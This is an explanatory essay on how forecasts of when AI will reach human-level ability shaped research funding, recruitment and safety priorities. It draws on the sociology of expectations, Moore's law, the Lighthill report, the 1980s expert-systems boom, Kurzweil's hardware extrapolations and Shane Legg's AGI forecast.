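# How popular AI timeline narratives shaped recruitment, funding and safety priorities

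## What a timeline narrative is and how its influence can be shown

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give it as a probability distribution over years, but readers tend to remember only one year. That year may be the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two can differ by several years. For example, a forecaster might give 2030 the highest probability of any year, at 12%, but put the median at 2036 because much of the probability falls in later years.

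Timeline narratives most often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Writers define AGI differently, so two people who predict it for the same year may be predicting different events.

A timeline narrative is a widely read account that combines such a forecast with a story about what will follow and what people should do about it. A counter-narrative disputes the date, the story or the priorities that others draw from it. Both kinds have competed since the 1960s, and they may have affected who enters the field, what funders pay for and which problems take priority in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Field-building combines recruitment and funding by paying for courses, fellowships, student groups and advice that bring people into a field. Its value depends partly on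 when AGI arrives, because a student who begins a doctorate today may need five years or more to become an independent researcher. That is a good investment if AGI is thirty years away but a doubtful one if it is four.

People who accept the same forecast can still disagree about what to do. Suppose three people all accept a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. The head of an AI company concludes that the company should hurry, since a less careful rival may otherwise get there first. A government official concludes that the state should fund safety research and write rules while there is time. A campaigner concludes that governments should stop the work, because nobody will know how to control such a system by then. Their conclusions differ because they disagree about whether rivals would carry on if one party stopped, whether safety research can finish in time, and how bad a failure would be. A timeline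 narrative includes claims about these questions as well as a date. Someone who changes career after reading one may therefore have responded to the argument about danger and hardly at all to the date, so evidence that the narrative influenced people is not necessarily evidence that the forecast did.

### The sociology of expectations

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about a technology's future affect money, careers and research in the present. Its scholars come mostly from science and technology studies, innovation studies and economics, and in 2002 some of them set up the Expectations Network to compare cases such as stem cells and nanotechnology. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe this approach as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. They examine how people use a prediction to raise money, coordinate work and manage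 uncertainty, rather than whether it will come true.

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is the field's standard introduction. The usual term for the effect of expectations is "performative", which Nerlich (2017) explains for non-specialists. People portray a future, others act on the portrayal, for instance by investing, and their actions help bring that future about.

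Much of this literature deals with hopeful promises, whereas many AI timeline narratives are warnings. But in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) applies the same ideas to pessimistic stories of disruption and AI, and asks why these stories have competed so well for public attention.

### From promise to requirement

The field's best-known claim is that promises turn into requirements. Harro van Lente argued this in *Promising technology* (1993) and returned to the theme in *Forceful Futures* (2000).

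1. Someone claims that a technology will be able to do a certain thing. At this point nobody owes anybody anything.
2. Other people take up the claim. Researchers cite it in proposals and officials put it on their agendas.
3. The possibility becomes an obligation. If the thing can be done and others are working on it, a laboratory or ministry that ignores it has to explain why. Engineers translate the promise into targets, often with dates.
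4. Funders set aside money and posts. Researchers gain a protected space, in which they can work for some years without a product to sell.
5. The researchers now have to meet the targets, including researchers who never made the original promise. Their results become material for new promises, and the cycle starts again.

This sequence doesn't require anyone to establish that the promise is true, only that people expect others to act on it. Van Lente's thesis gives the worldwide race for high-definition television as an example. A vague promise can also stall partway through. Officials find it easy to endorse, but firms hold back because nobody has specified what buyers will want, and each firm waits for the others. A date supplies only one of the missing specifics.

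Xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients, went through much of the sequence in the 1990s, and Brown and Michael interviewed people who had been close to the field. New methods of gene transfer seemed to offer a way around the immune system's rejection of pig organs. One of the main British companies expected clinical trials in 1996. A large pharmaceutical firm invested heavily because it saw a market for its immunosuppressive drugs, and kidney patients' associations pushed hard for the technology. The government's regulatory committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, because everyone was thinking of whole organs rather than nerve cells. Researchers then found further immune barriers beyond the one they had planned for.

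By that time the promise had influenced where an industry put its money and who sat on a committee, but it had not come true. A forecast's accuracy does not determine its influence. Brown and Michael also point out that entrepreneurs can profit early from a rising share price, while the later loss from a failed promise usually falls on investors, patients and public bodies.

### Who is surest, and how people retell old forecasts

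How strongly people believe a promise depends partly on how far they are from the work behind it. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that the most certain people are those who use the knowledge without producing it. Researchers are less certain because they have seen how messy their own experiments are. Competitors and opponents are also less certain, for reasons that may be moral, economic or political as much as technical. If uncertainty is plotted against distance from the making of the knowledge, the users therefore sit in a trough between these two groups. The paper calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it. If AI follows this pattern, the firmest belief in a particular date should be found among investors, officials and new recruits, who are one step away from the people who train the models.

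Brown and Michael accept the pattern but note that scientists who need money make very confident promises, which seems to put the makers of knowledge in the wrong place on the graph. They answer that the same scientist can have doubts as a researcher and, as an entrepreneur, use the research to attract investment. Many of the UK AI specialists whom Galanos interviewed for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) admitted to slightly exaggerating their promises when they sought funds. This matters for AI timelines because the head of an AI laboratory may know the technology as well as anyone and also be using it to raise billions, and a reader cannot tell from a forecast alone which role produced it.

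The trough also changes over time. In xenotransplantation, fewer people remained confident as the obstacles accumulated, and former optimists came to describe the optimism as naïve. A prominent researcher told Brown and Michael of having "never really quite" understood why people had been so optimistic. Brown and Michael call such memories of past expectations "retrospecting prospects", and the use of those memories to argue about what comes next "prospecting retrospects".

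Their interviewees agreed about the past but disagreed about what it implied. A renal surgeon who had watched xenotransplantation fail saw no reason to expect obstacles as great for stem cells, since putting a pig's kidney into a person went against basic biology and growing human cells did not. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles, because the pressure to raise money produced the same hype everywhere. Neither was a neutral observer, since the surgeon's distinction helped stem cell research win support and the researcher's scepticism made support harder to get. Arguments over AI timelines take the same form when one writer cites the failed forecasts of earlier decades as a lesson and another replies that the technology is different this time.

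Retrospective testimony is awkward to use because people tend to revise their memory of past expectations to fit how things turned out, as Brown and Michael note, and they retell those expectations to serve present purposes.

### Forecasts that change their own chances

A performative forecast is one that changes the chance of what it predicts. Let *p* be the probability of an event if nobody publishes the forecast, and *q* the probability if somebody does. The forecast is to some degree self-fulfilling if *q* is greater than *p*, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and self-defeating if *q* is smaller, as when a flood warning leads a town to raise its dykes. Once somebody has published the forecast, nobody can observe *p*, because the case without the forecast never happened.

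Moore's law is the standard example, and it began as a sales argument. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, wanted to convince readers of *Electronics* magazine that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. In Mollick's (2006) reconstruction, Moore reasoned that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each until defects in the silicon ruin too many chips. The cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point gives the most economical number of components per chip. Moore plotted that number using the five data points available and found that it doubled every year. Ten more doublings, a factor of 1,024, would take a chip from about 60 components to somewhat more than 60,000. Moore's published figure for 1975 was 65,000.

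The industry met Moore's forecast. In 1975 he lowered the expected rate to a doubling every two years, and by the 1990s he was describing the law as in one respect "a self-fulfilling prophecy". *Gordon E. Moore*, a September 1997 interview in Scientific American, describes how companies spent what it took to stay on the curve because they knew that falling behind would make them uncompetitive. Japanese manufacturers had struggled with an industry that seemed to move at random. Then they saw that memory chips quadrupled in capacity each generation, from one megabit to four, 16 and 64. They followed the same pattern and became formidable competitors. Industry groups later drew up road maps for staying on the curve, and each firm tried to get ahead of it.

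*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore designed his law as a tool for pushing innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel depended on other corporations for new materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and close associates promoted the law across the industry and established the national and later international road maps that set its pace. This follows van Lente's sequence but adds a timetable, so that equipment suppliers that had promised nothing in 1965 had targets to meet decades later.

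The example calls for caution because, as Mollick shows, Moore's law looks more accurate than it was. Its content kept changing. In the late 1970s memory chips became the measure of progress, and microprocessors, which packed in fewer transistors, dropped off the graph. The 1975 revision rested partly on a new kind of memory that failed, so the slowdown came almost at once instead of over five years, as Moore had predicted. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another. He still regards it as self-fulfilling, but some of the fit between forecast and outcome came from adjusting the forecast.

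The other reason is the missing *p*. Van Gerven asks in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* whether the progress was inevitable. Smaller components were cheaper, so firms would have had a motive to shrink them even if Moore had never drawn a graph. The road maps are good evidence that Moore's law coordinated the industry's timing, but nobody can tell from the record how many years of progress it added.

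Forecasts in the same industry could make themselves either less or more likely to come true. Chip engineers regularly identified "red brick walls", obstacles that seemed likely to halt progress, and then overcame them. Within the industry, such warnings tend to be self-defeating because they show engineers where to work. A writer at the analysis firm TechInsights recalls that outsiders took "Moore's Law is dead" to mean that innovation in semiconductors was dead, and that the industry began to have trouble attracting talent in the second half of the 1990s. If that account is right, a prediction of stagnation made stagnation a little more likely by discouraging recruits. A forecast of AGI could likewise hasten it by drawing investors and engineers to AI, or delay it by persuading governments to intervene, and a widely read forecast may do both.

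### Five kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence can support a claim that a narrative changed careers, budgets or research priorities. From weakest to strongest, they are timing alone, a participant's recollection, a survey, a written decision that cites the forecast as its reason, and an experiment.

Timing alone shows only that a change followed a narrative. It can rule influence out, because a book cannot have caused a grant that a funder approved before anyone had read the book or its drafts, but it does little to show that influence occurred. For example, the chip industry had trouble hiring after talk of the end of Moore's law, but the internet boom was offering engineers other jobs in the same years. With AI, the usual alternative explanations are technical progress, richer donors and personal contacts, any of which might produce both a popular forecast and a rise in spending.

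A participant's recollection can help explain how a narrative influenced decisions. Moore could describe how the curve entered competitors' planning, which no list of dates would reveal. Recollection is strongest when people report their own reasons, but Moore was partly reporting those of other companies. Brown and Michael's findings about retelling also weaken this kind of evidence. Founders have an interest in a good origin story, and someone who read a famous book after a friend had already persuaded them may sincerely remember the book as the reason. Even an accurate memory shows only that the narrative contributed to a decision, since the same person might have reached that decision another way.

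Surveys ask many people the same question, which shows how common an experience is. They also let a researcher compare a narrative with other influences, if the questionnaire lists them. But a survey of safety workers reaches only people who entered the field and stayed, so it misses readers who found the narrative unconvincing and those who avoided or left the field because of it. The answers are also still recollections, which tend to make the past seem neater than it was, and a large sample doesn't remove any bias the respondents share.

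A written decision is a grant explanation, strategy memo, founding document or official plan in which the people responsible give the forecast as a reason. It has an advantage over memory because it was written before the outcome was known, and it often ties the reason to a specific sum or programme. But in van Lente's account, people use promises to legitimise action as well as to guide it, so a funder may cite a short timeline to justify a grant it had already decided to make for other reasons. The case that the forecast influenced the decision is much stronger if the funder's decisions changed when its forecast changed, or if the document explains what the funder would have done if the forecast date had been later.

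In an experiment, a researcher randomly assigns people to read a forecast or not, then compares what they believe or do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference beyond chance comes from the forecast. This is the only one of the five that estimates the missing *p* directly. If the researcher varies the date and keeps the story fixed, an experiment can also separate the effect of the forecast from that of the narrative around it, which the other four rarely can. But experiments are far removed from the decisions that matter most. Participants typically answer questions about their intentions within minutes of reading, and many in the comparison group will have met the story before. Researchers also can't randomly assign billionaires to read a book and then track what their foundations fund over the following years. For a single large grant, a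 frank memo from the time may be more informative than a well-run experiment on students, though the experiment is stronger evidence that forecasts can change minds at all.

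## The Lighthill report, the Fifth Generation project and government money

The first AI timelines came from people building the field. Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell founded the AI laboratory at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and write music that critics admired. By 1960 he expected machines to be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The British mathematician I. J. Good, who expected intelligent machines to design still better ones, guessed in 1962 that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" for about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later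 than his 1962 guess.

Muehlhauser (2016), who read many of these forecasts in context for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon's much-quoted remark that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years comes from a passage on comparative advantage, in which he expected people to keep many jobs, such as those in rough surroundings or those that involve dealing with others face to face. In 1970 the magazine Life quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the journalist made other plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". A survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field is a better guide to what specialists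 thought by 1972. Of those who answered, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh points out that early AI produced little anyone could sell, so its laboratories had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. The most important sponsor was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than everyone else combined. MIT and Stanford received most of the money, without competitive review or any commitment to specific results. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) likewise attributes the growth of the American research community largely to public money.

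None of this shows that an official approved a grant because of Simon's dates. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, who soon became the first head of ARPA's computing office, did cite a cautious forecast, an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He argued that until then computers should work closely with people, and ARPA went on to fund such interactive computing as well as AI. But he added that this period might last 10 years or 500, so his case depended little on the date.

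People could also use a distant date as a reason to postpone a safety problem. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked what people would do if machines became smarter than them and began to take over. He answered that this was a long way off, if it ever happened.

### What Lighthill argued

In September 1971, Brian Flowers, head of Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), wrote to the applied mathematician James Lighthill. The SRC was the main public funder of British university science, and according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Flowers wanted a report to help it decide on requests for AI funding. Lighthill specialised in fluid dynamics and had been director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment. *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* presents his findings as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He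 later charged £491.40 for 39 days' work.

Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines for practical tasks in industry and elsewhere. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the building of robots, which was also supposed to link A and C into a general science of machine intelligence. Lighthill thought A and C worth supporting because industry could judge the first, and biologists and psychologists the second. Category B had no comparable outside judges, and Lighthill found its results disappointing and doubted that it linked the other two.

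His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a solution has to consider sequences of choices, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. With ten options at each step, ten steps give ten billion sequences. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. Methods that worked on small problems therefore failed on larger ones, and better hardware would not solve this. Lighthill made the same criticism of automatic theorem proving, which he had put in category A. He praised SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for discussing and moving simulated toy blocks in ordinary English, but wrote that "one swallow does not make a summer". Winograd later said that the program's impressive dialogue had been carefully scripted.

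The SRC published the report in 1973 together with comments by other scientists. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, agreed that AI's main value lay in explaining human thought, but thought Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. Donald Michie, who led Britain's best-known AI group, also at Edinburgh, complained into the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and hasty. John McCarthy, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote that if the three categories were taken seriously, most AI researchers lost intellectual contact with Lighthill at once. Yet Michie had drawn almost the same categories in a report to the SRC in the mid-1960s, as two large areas joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. Agar (2020) concludes in *What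 is science for?* that Lighthill must have taken them from Michie, directly or indirectly.

### Did the report cause an AI winter?

An AI winter is a period when confidence in AI and funding for it collapse. In the usual story, the counter-narrative in Lighthill's report caused the first one. The British government supposedly responded by ending support for AI in all but two universities, and funders abroad then began to scrutinize the field more closely. The introduction to an online copy of the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, although research continued.

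Agar's archival work shows that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on what looked like an independent report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Haigh goes further and writes that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. If the council was already leaning that way, the report gave it a respectable reason for a decision it might have made anyway. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticism to his career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. On this reading, Lighthill would have objected to much of category B even if Simon and Minsky had never published predictions with dates.

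The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar cites, found that Michie's group had also annoyed Edinburgh departments with many students to teach, because of its concentration of talent, its publicity and its light teaching load. In a letter of 1982, Lighthill maintained that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. Michie accepted early retirement that year. Lighthill was defending his own work, and a month before the letter Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had called for a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that AI there had flourished less than he claimed.

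The case that the Lighthill report caused cuts in the United States is weaker, because two important cuts came before it. Funding for machine translation largely ended after 1966, when a scientific panel called ALPAC reported that useful translation of general scientific text was not in immediate prospect. Funding for neural networks dwindled after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on the limits of simple ones. A third cause of the American cuts, in Haigh's account, was a 1973 law that barred ARPA from paying for work without a direct military purpose. Congress passed it during the Vietnam War out of concern about the military's power over university research, and it affected many fields besides AI.

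The American AI community did not shrink either. By Haigh's count, SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, when one ACM member in eleven belonged. The ACM itself grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. SIGART membership doesn't measure research jobs, in America or in Britain, and Haigh allows that the elite laboratories that relied on DARPA may have suffered while interest spread elsewhere. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse set off by one British report.

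### Japan's ten-year plan

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could address in ordinary language. The project started in 1982, just as expert systems were making AI look profitable. An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge as rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote rules, tested them and went back to the specialist when the program made a mistake. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing plans. It began with 480 rules, and DEC estimated that XCON and a sister system together saved over $40 million a year.

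Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and former student of Simon's, used the Japanese plan to argue for a large American programme. He and the writer Pamela McCorduck made the case in their 1983 bestseller *The Fifth Generation*. Feigenbaum warned that Japan had overtaken the United States in televisions and motorcycles, and would do the same in computing unless the US government invested heavily in expert systems. He wanted a national effort like the space shuttle programme. Feigenbaum knew the technology as well as anyone, but he also co-founded three companies in the field.

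Few people in this campaign were forecasting human-level AI. Muehlhauser judges that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial systems, and the collection of published forecasts he examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The urgency came from Japan's schedule, and politicians could fear that Japan would finish first without having an opinion on when machines would match people.

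In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column in the same series, Haigh writes that fear of Japan "unlocked the public purse" in the 1980s, as fear of the Soviet Union had done before. Britain launched the Alvey Programme, and Europe set up ESPRIT, a cross-border research programme. American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium with government backing. Another reason for the spending was that many politicians believed microcomputers were about to create an "information society" in which computing would matter more to a country than traditional manufacturing.

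The Alvey programme restored British funding that had disappeared after the Lighthill report, partly under a new name, "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Expert systems for industry were the sort of practical work that Lighthill had approved of in his category A, so the government could resume funding without deciding that he had been wrong about general machine intelligence.

The MCC's most ambitious AI project was Cyc, led by Doug Lenat. Lenat wanted to give a computer everyday knowledge, and estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 years of human work. After that, the program was supposed to learn the rest by reading. Cyc never reached that stage, and a private company took the project over in 1994 as the MCC was falling apart.

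### Strategic Computing

The American government's largest response to the Fifth Generation project was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine. The initiative funded chips, parallel computers and AI software simultaneously. Planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were nearly good enough, and that faster computers would make them ready for large-scale use.

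DARPA's managers disagreed about how to sell the programme. Robert Kahn, who had shaped it, thought technological development was too uncertain to name the final products in advance. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, understood the uncertainty but knew that a bigger budget required examples. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success in Washington to his willingness to name applications. These included a vehicle that would drive itself and a system that would assist a fighter pilot. Once Congress had paid for them, the examples became targets researchers had to meet, much as van Lente's account of promises and requirements would predict.

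Speech recognition made good progress, but the vehicle and the pilot's assistant did not succeed. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987, although work at Carnegie Mellon under the same programme helped later self-driving cars. Budget cuts under President Reagan reduced the effort further. Roland and Shiman write in *Strategic Computing* (2002), the history on which Haigh relies, that DARPA's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". They moved the money to high-performance numerical computing. In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of that history, Gwern calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals came too early.

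Some researchers had warned that this could happen. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, five years later, the self-driving vehicles and the Fifth Generation project had failed, every startup had closed and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects. He said that some people called this scenario the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that might follow a war. He thought it unlikely but wanted to prevent it by restraining researchers and educating the public. The warning failed, and by the end of the decade, Haigh writes, events were following the scenario closely.

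The expert systems industry collapsed without a sceptical report. Companies had bought the software to save on experts, then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain the rules and infrastructure of its own systems. Few other firms could afford that, especially since the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists. Relational databases came to market at about the same time, also from startups with university connections, and made lasting fortunes because ordinary companies could use them. This suggests that whether a boom lasted depended more on the product than on the hype.

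### What past promises did to later ones

The early forecasts most visibly affected what researchers were later willing to predict. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. When money returned in the 1980s, older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming. Muehlhauser chose not to collect funding data, so his work is less useful for judging how the forecasts affected budgets.

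He also asked whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thinks he might well have if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, which an analyst for a large funder might have spent, he expects he would have sided with sceptics such as Shannon. He was particularly impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 critique he considers largely correct about the methods of the day. He was guessing with hindsight, but his answer implies that a careful funder could have found good reasons for doubt before the Lighthill report.

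Galanos compared documents from the periods of hype before 1975 and in the 1980s with interviews of 25 UK specialists between 2017 and 2019. The documents suggest that researchers often hoped to build machines that think, while funders wanted industrial benefits or military tools. Over time, the funders' preferences, academic rivalry and international competition narrowed the field's aims. The interviewees were roughly divided between "romantic" researchers, who wanted to advance AI as a science, and others who treated hype as an opportunity and shaped their proposals to fit government strategies. Many interviewees worried that hype could harm their work by making people expect, or fear, more than researchers could deliver.

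Galanos objects to the idea of AI winters because AI is a bundle of technologies, some of which keep improving when confidence in the others falls, and because the seasonal metaphor makes another collapse sound inevitable. He argues that hype moves from one social group to another rather than fading. This claim is hard to test with 25 interviews from one country, but it would explain why the 1980s boom began among companies and governments after many AI researchers had become cautious.

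### Students, conferences and a dropped label

By 1984, during the boom, companies were competing for anyone who could claim a few months of AI experience. The bust was hardest on people at the start of their careers, because grants became harder to win and that left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. *Between the Booms* (Haigh, 2024) found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that many established professors left for other areas. In South Korea, by contrast, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

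Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The exact years should be read with caution because one of the largest conferences met only every other year, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* fills such gaps with the average of the meetings on either side. *Whither AI*, a 2005 reflection in AI Magazine, says that from 1993 to 1995 the field struggled with its identity and feared another AI winter.

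Attendance figures also exaggerate how many people stopped doing this kind of work, because many continued it under other names. During the 1990s companies began to sell rule-based programs, the heart of expert systems, as "business logic". Researchers on neural networks preferred "machine learning" and later "deep learning", partly because the bust had stigmatised the older term and partly because supporters of rule-based methods dominated the AI societies. From 1987 neural network researchers had their own conference, now called NeurIPS, which by the 2010s was much larger than the main American AI meeting. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the revival of neural networks, had left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in the 1980s, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on Reagan's missile defence plan. The AI and machine learning communities were still separate in 2011, when the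 chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee and few were interested.

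## Kurzweil's dates and the founders of DeepMind and the Singularity Institute

While many researchers were avoiding the label "artificial intelligence", three writers outside the field's mainstream continued to predict machines that would match or surpass people. The roboticist Hans Moravec did so in *Mind Children* (1988), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in a 1993 article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Vinge's article popularised the "technological singularity", the point at which machines smarter than people start to change the world faster than people can foresee. Their predictions all relied on the falling price of computing. Shane Legg, who read Kurzweil, later co-founded DeepMind, which he calls the first AGI company.

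### A date from the price of computing

The argument compares *R*, an estimate of how many calculations per second the brain performs, with *C*, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys today. If the computing power that this sum buys doubles every *d* years, it will match the brain's after *d* × log₂(*R*/*C*) years.

Kurzweil's 1999 book estimated *R* by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. He estimated that about $2,000 worth of specialised chips could perform 2 × 10⁹ such calculations per second in 1997, and that this number would double every year. Matching *R* would therefore take a ten-million-fold increase, or about 23 doublings, which gives a date of 2020. The book also forecast that a $1,000 computer would roughly match the brain in 2019, a prediction quoted by AGIRecord,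 a website that tracks such forecasts.

Even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes this date little. If the brain performs a thousand times more computation than Kurzweil thought, computers need ten more doublings and the date moves to 2030. The growth rate matters more, since a doubling every two years gives about 2043 even with his original estimate. Moravec put the brain at only 10¹³ operations per second, 2,000 times less than Kurzweil did. He still expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level by 2030, about ten years later than Kurzweil's date, because he assumed slower growth.

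These dates are for hardware, and they become dates for AI only if suitable programs exist by then. The amount of computing an AI needs depends on its algorithms as well as on the brain, and nobody had a trend line for algorithms. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, call this argument "Moore's law hence AI". They distinguish "grind", progress through money and hard work, from insight, which is much harder to schedule. Extrapolating hardware is enough only if the forecaster can show that AI needs no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skip this step.

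Kurzweil expected the software to come from copying the brain. In March 1999 he told The Christian Science Monitor, in *'Human' machines*, that by 2029 people would be able to scan a brain in full detail and recreate its processes in a computer. He chose the same year for computers passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and in 2005 he put the singularity at 2045. But his answer about software relied on a forecast about neuroscience, which had no trend behind it either. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, attacked that forecast in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Allen mostly disagreed with Kurzweil about how fast brain science and AI were progressing.

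### The forecast Shane Legg kept

The best evidence that Kurzweil influenced a founder comes from Legg himself. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a podcast interview from October 2023, Legg says that he formed his beliefs about AGI around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He accepted its claims that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He expected algorithms that could exploit both to become more valuable, so people would look harder for them, and each success would attract more investment. He calculated that during the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

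Legg's blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, from the end of 2009, supports the date. He wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He had now worked out a distribution with a mode of 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. At the end of 2011 he announced that the mode and mean were unchanged.

Legg's reasons are less consistent. In the 2009 post, he treats computing power as a nearly solved problem and algorithms as the main question. Much of his confidence then came from neuroscience. Researchers had found that the brain learns from rewards in ways that engineers could copy, and he guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute for the cortex within ten years. His argument in the post does not rely on the growth of the world's data. By 2023, language models trained on enormous amounts of text had made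 the data argument look prescient. Legg may have held both views all along, but this is the kind of retelling that Brown and Michael warn about, and the date is better documented than the reasoning behind it.

Legg's range of likely dates also widened. Carl Shulman, a reader of the 2009 post, objected that to justify such a narrow range, Legg had to explain why others with similar knowledge disagreed, and gave the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as an example. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. In 2009 Legg had put the chance of AGI arriving after 2036 at 10% at most. In a written interview from about 2011, he gave that same chance to AGI arriving after 2050, although he still gave even odds of AGI by 2028.

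Legg has kept close to that year since. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he guessed that "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks people typically can, was about two years away. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He also rejected claims by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had already arrived.

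Legg credits the book with his forecast, which is a smaller claim than crediting it with his career. An article on the legal website JD Supra goes further and says that his foresight led him back to university for a doctorate. But it dates his return to 2008, the year he finished his thesis, so it is weak evidence about his thinking when he enrolled.

The forecast worried Legg as well as exciting him. On 31 October 2009, he spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. His last slide set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, which *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes as the climax of the talk. When Legg co-founded DeepMind about a year later, he already associated his date with danger.

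### An institute that set out to build AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so its first safety problem was how to design an AI that it hoped to build itself. "Friendly" meant safe for people and well disposed to them, and Yudkowsky published a long technical treatment of the idea in 2001. The institute changed its stated purpose in 2007, and *Timeline of AI safety* describes a shift from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and later changed its research plans again.

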